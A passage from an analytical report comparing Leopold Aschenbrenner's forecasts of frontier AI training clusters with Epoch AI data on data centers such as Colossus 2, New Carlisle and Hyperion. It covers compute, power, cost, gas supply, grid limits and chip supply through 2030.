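| June 2025 | 270,000 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 398 MW | $15.1 billion |
| June 2026 | 820,000 | Colossus 2 | 1.11 million | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| November 2026 | 1.4 million | Colossus 2 | 1.48 million | 1,246 MW | ~$47 billion |
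| January 2028 (planned) | 4.9 million | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 1,632 MW | ~$62 billion |

The last two costs assume the same price per watt as the others. Facility power is 20% to 50% higher than the IT power shown.

### 2024 and 2025

Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX) built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), construction began in late April 2024 and 100,000 H100s were running by 2 September. The cluster matches the chip and cost columns of the 2024 row, but that row was hardly a forecast, since construction had started several weeks before Aschenbrenner published his essay.

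The table's power figure for 2024 was too low. Colossus 1 needed 139 MW for its computing hardware alone, compared with 100 MW in the table. Google's data center in Papillion had even more IT power, 237 MW in August 2024, but only 80,000 H100-equivalents, because its chips did much less computing per watt.

An audit of the essay's forecasts, based on public data up to June 2025, found the largest cluster running late. By then the table implied about 300,000 H100-equivalents, 0.3 GW and $15 billion. The audit looked for clusters that companies had tied to a single training job, and the largest it could verify had 100,000 to 150,000 chips. It put the shortfall at 0.17 to 0.5 OOM. (A cluster of 150,000 is really 0.3 OOM short of 300,000. The lower figure fits a cluster of 200,000, which Colossus 1 had reached that February.)

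Later data in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) show that Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was on schedule after all, reaching 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. Epoch AI inferred the date from satellite images of finished roofs, and that October the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running there. But the audit measured training jobs, and nobody has shown that Anthropic used the whole site for one, so the shortfall the audit found may well have been real for training clusters.

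### The 2026 row

Colossus 2, also in Memphis, passed 1 million H100-equivalents in June 2026, about two months before the trend reached that size. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists 278,000 in October 2025, 556,000 in April 2026 and 1.11 million in June. With a cost of $35.8 billion and 946 MW of power, the data center matched every column of the table's 2026 row. Including cooling and other overhead, it needed 1.1 to 1.4 GW, still close to the table's rough 1 GW.

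Colossus 2's lead by power is recent. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first, at 1,037 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle has only 818,000 H100-equivalents because its Trainium2 chips need about 1.27 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.85 kW for the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2.

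On 29 November, Musk posted that a new 500-kilovolt connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, would add almost 1 GW to the site's supply. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), TVA has given no capacity or date for the link, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. A week later, Musk said the site's IT power would double in about 30 days, which would bring it to about 2.5 GW, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, a Chinese news report. At its present efficiency, the site would then hold almost 3 million H100-equivalents in January 2027, nearly twice what Aschenbrenner's trend gives for that month. In August, Epoch AI expected the site to reach only 1.5 GW by the end of February.

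### Growth rates and prices at the largest sites

In a June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data center had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024. Aschenbrenner assumed 3.16x. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the ten successive records, then repeated the analysis 1,000 times with random errors added to the sizes and dates. The middle 90% of the results ran from 2.3x to 5.1x, so the data are also consistent with the 2.5x a year that Pilz and colleagues found for supercomputers in general.

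Power has grown more slowly than computing. In September, Epoch AI applied the same kind of fit to the six power records since mid-2024 and got 2.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.9x to 2.7x. Dividing the growth rate of computing by that of power implies that computing per watt at the record sites has grown about 1.4x a year. Aschenbrenner left this improvement out of his power column.

The June 2026 figures for Colossus 2 give three useful ratios:

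- **Cost per H100-equivalent:** about $32,000, down from $53,000 at Colossus 1.
- **IT power per H100-equivalent:** 0.85 kW, down from 1.39 kW.
- **Cost per watt of IT power:** about $38, the same as at Colossus 1.

At $38 per watt, $1 trillion buys about 26 GW of IT power, or 32 to 40 GW with overhead, well short of the 100 GW in the table's last row. At $32,000 each, the same $1 trillion buys 31 million H100-equivalents. For it to buy 100 million by August 2030, FLOP per dollar would have to improve by 34% a year, close to the 35% Aschenbrenner assumed.

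Epoch AI's cost figures come to about $38 per watt for Colossus 1, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle at nearly every stage of construction, even though the sites use different chips from different companies. This uniformity suggests that Epoch AI calculates cost from power. If so, its figures are not independent evidence that the price per watt has stayed constant, and the fall in cost per H100-equivalent only reflects the gain in efficiency.

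### From data center to training cluster

Aschenbrenner's table is about training clusters, and Epoch AI warns that the largest data center it lists is not necessarily the largest training cluster. Colossus 2 is used by SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. If the three shared it equally, each would have about 490,000 H100-equivalents, or half the number in the table's 2026 row. Only Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which it did not build. SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to let Anthropic use all of it.

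Much of the hardware also runs finished models for customers. In a footnote to Situational Awareness in 2024, Aschenbrenner noted that only about 45,000 of the 350,000 H100s that Meta was buying were in its largest training clusters. He expected a strong majority of all AI chips to be used for running models as products grew.

However, a lab can network several sites into one cluster. Epoch AI calls this uncommon and says that companies have demonstrated it only below the frontier, although Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly trained major models this way. The data therefore show that companies can build a site of the size in the 2026 row on time, but not that anyone has trained a model on a million H100-equivalents.

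Epoch AI could also have missed a larger site. Its June dataset covered 26% of the world's AI computing power, though Epoch AI searched for the largest sites first. Epoch AI concentrates on the United States, so it may have missed a large site abroad. The one large Chinese site it has studied in detail, Huawei's data center in Horinger, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

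### The 2028 row

For 2028, the table lists 10 million H100-equivalents, 10 GW and a cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. No site that Epoch AI tracks comes close to any of these figures. The largest by computing power is Meta's Hyperion, with a projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. The largest by power is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in the second quarter, or about 3 GW with overhead. At $38 per watt before overhead, Fairwater would cost about $86 billion. If its chips were as efficient as those planned for Hyperion, it would hold about 5 million H100-equivalents, half the table's figure.

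Aschenbrenner's trend reaches 3.7 million in about October 2027, only three months before Hyperion would. The gap widens during 2028, when the trend doubles to 10 million by August and no data center on Epoch AI's list keeps pace.

The power data show the same slowdown. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 roughly follow the 2.3x trend into early 2027, but the three record-setting sites planned for 2028 have about half the power expected from that trend. When Epoch AI allowed the growth rate to change, the rate for the planned sites fell to 1.5x a year. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a real slowdown because it depends on five projects that may change.

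Companies may well build larger sites than the list contains, because Epoch AI includes a planned data center only once construction has started. Companies now go from empty land to a working site in under two years, so a site due to open in late 2028 might not have broken ground by December 2026.

The plans it does list are also uncertain in both directions. Its June projections for autumn 2026 can be checked against its estimates from the end of November:

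- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1 million H100-equivalents by 1 November, and did.
- Meta's Prometheus was due to reach 1 million by 1 October, but had 770,000.
- A site in Cedar Rapids run by the developer QTS was due to reach 990,000 by mid-November, but was not among the five largest, for which 770,000 would have been enough.
- Colossus 2 was ahead, having grown by a third when Epoch AI had expected no change before February.

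SpaceX has the most ambitious plans. It has asked for up to 6 GW of power for a campus in Cochise County, Arizona, which Musk named Colossus 3 in late November, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). If the 6 GW includes cooling, it would support 4 to 5 GW of computing hardware. With chips as efficient as those planned for Hyperion, that would be 9 to 11 million H100-equivalents, enough for this site alone to reach the figure in the table's 2028 row.

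SpaceX's Arizona campus is unlikely to be ready by August 2028. To meet that date, the company would have to build three to four times as fast as it did at Colossus 2, which went from land clearing to 946 MW in less than 16 months. Occhino (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* that the company's plans in Arizona and Texas face votes on 9 December, and that Arizona's attorney general has asked the county to delay. The headline's $74 billion would pay for only about 2 GW at Epoch AI's price per watt, so it probably covers a first phase or leaves out most of the chips.

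The company's total capacity could pass 10 GW much sooner. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that SpaceX has 3.6 GW under construction at several sites and now plans about 13 GW in 2027. They have identified more than 9 GW of the 13 GW and think the target is possible. This capacity would count toward Aschenbrenner's 2028 row only if SpaceX, or a customer, could train one model across the sites.

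### Could the United States power the 2030 cluster?

Aschenbrenner thinks power is probably the biggest supply-side constraint, and he sees natural gas as the solution. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania were producing about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day when he wrote. He estimates that this gas could run just under 150 GW of simple generators, or 250 GW of more efficient combined-cycle plants. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells. Forty drilling rigs, each completing three wells a month, could drill them in ten months, and the Marcellus had 40 more rigs in 2019 than in 2024. The power plants would cost about $100 billion and take about two years to build.

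His drilling figures are not quite consistent. If a new well produces 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, as he says, 100 GW would take about 1,400 wells with combined-cycle plants or 2,400 with simple generators, which 40 rigs would need 12 to 20 months to drill. He also says that one rig could replace the wells as they ran dry, but his estimate of 20 billion cubic feet per well implies seven to twelve rigs. Neither mistake matters much, because the numbers are still small for the US gas industry. It also seems more likely that the cluster would need 25 to 40 GW, and so less than half as much gas.

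Colossus 2 is the best evidence that his approach can work, because the largest data center in the world got its power in little over a year, largely without waiting for the grid. When residents of Memphis resisted gas turbines, xAI bought a former Duke Energy plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, according to The Decoder. Regulators there let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a full permit, and new power lines and Tesla batteries carry the power to the data center. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the generating capacity for Colossus 2 at about 1.3 GW, mainly gas and batteries.

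Many other developers want to do the same. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, and another 200 GW of new fossil-fuel plants for the grid, due in large part to data centers. Manufacturers would have to supply turbines for all these planned plants at once. Aschenbrenner expected turbines to be harder to get than gas. A long wait for delivery could stop a trillion-dollar project, but a higher price alone would not, since 40 GW of plants would cost $100 billion even at $2,500 per kilowatt.

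Large grid connections look harder. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, says the SpaceX campus would need close to 20% of the state's current generating capacity (Davis, 2026, *Mayes says SpaceX data center could put Arizona's energy supply at risk*). On that basis, a 100 GW cluster would need more than three times the state's total capacity. SpaceX expects $3.6 billion of grid upgrades and may use gas turbines until the connection is ready. PJM, which runs the largest regional grid in the country, has a capacity shortfall of 6.8 GW, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026).

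Aschenbrenner wrote that the barriers were "entirely self-made", and blamed climate commitments, permits and regulation. Climate commitments have mattered less than he feared, judging by how much gas developers plan to burn. Local opposition, which he hardly discusses, matters more. In a Gallup poll from March 2026 cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers after OpenAI's partner SoftBank began building one there, and residents are fighting another OpenAI site in Michigan, according to Epoch AI. A company can move a 1 GW project to the next county or state, as xAI did with its turbines, but it would have far fewer places to move a 30 GW project.

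### Chips, money and the path to 2030

Aschenbrenner was less worried about chips. AI used less than 10% of TSMC's leading-edge production in 2024, so it could grow by taking capacity from phones and other products. To supply hundreds of millions of AI chips a year, TSMC would eventually have to build dozens of factories at about $20 billion each, and expand at least twice as fast as it had in the previous five years. He thought the total cost, including memory and packaging, could exceed $1 trillion.

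Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The 2030 cluster would need 100 million, about five times as many. The largest site in March 2026 had about 3.4% of the chips sold, and at that share, a cluster of 100 million would require almost 3 billion worldwide. Aschenbrenner expects shipments of only "many hundreds of millions" in 2030. So even if chip production grows as fast as he projects, one company would have to put a much larger share of the world's chips into a single cluster than any site had in March 2026.

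He also thought that willingness to spend was not the limit, at least for training clusters. That has held so far, but companies have less room to increase spending. Epoch AI found that spending on AI computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026. It also projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or raise money to keep expanding. In a case study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

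The forecast for 2030 depends heavily on whether the slowdown in the 2028 plans is real. If the largest site grew from Colossus 2's mid-2026 size at Epoch AI's historical rates for four years, it would have about 130 million H100-equivalents and 26 GW of IT power, and would cost about $1 trillion. That is close to Aschenbrenner's 2030 row in compute and cost, but with about a quarter of the power. Across the range of growth rates in Epoch AI's simulations, the site would have between 31 million and 750 million H100-equivalents.

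Extrapolating from the planned sites gives a smaller result. If Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest site in May 2028, at 2.3 GW, the largest site in August 2030 would be about 6 GW at the slower growth rate of 1.5x a year, or 15 GW if growth returned to 2.3x. Pilz and colleagues' projection of 9 GW falls between the two. A site of 6 to 15 GW would hold roughly 30 to 70 million H100-equivalents if chip efficiency kept improving by 1.34x a year from the level planned for Hyperion.
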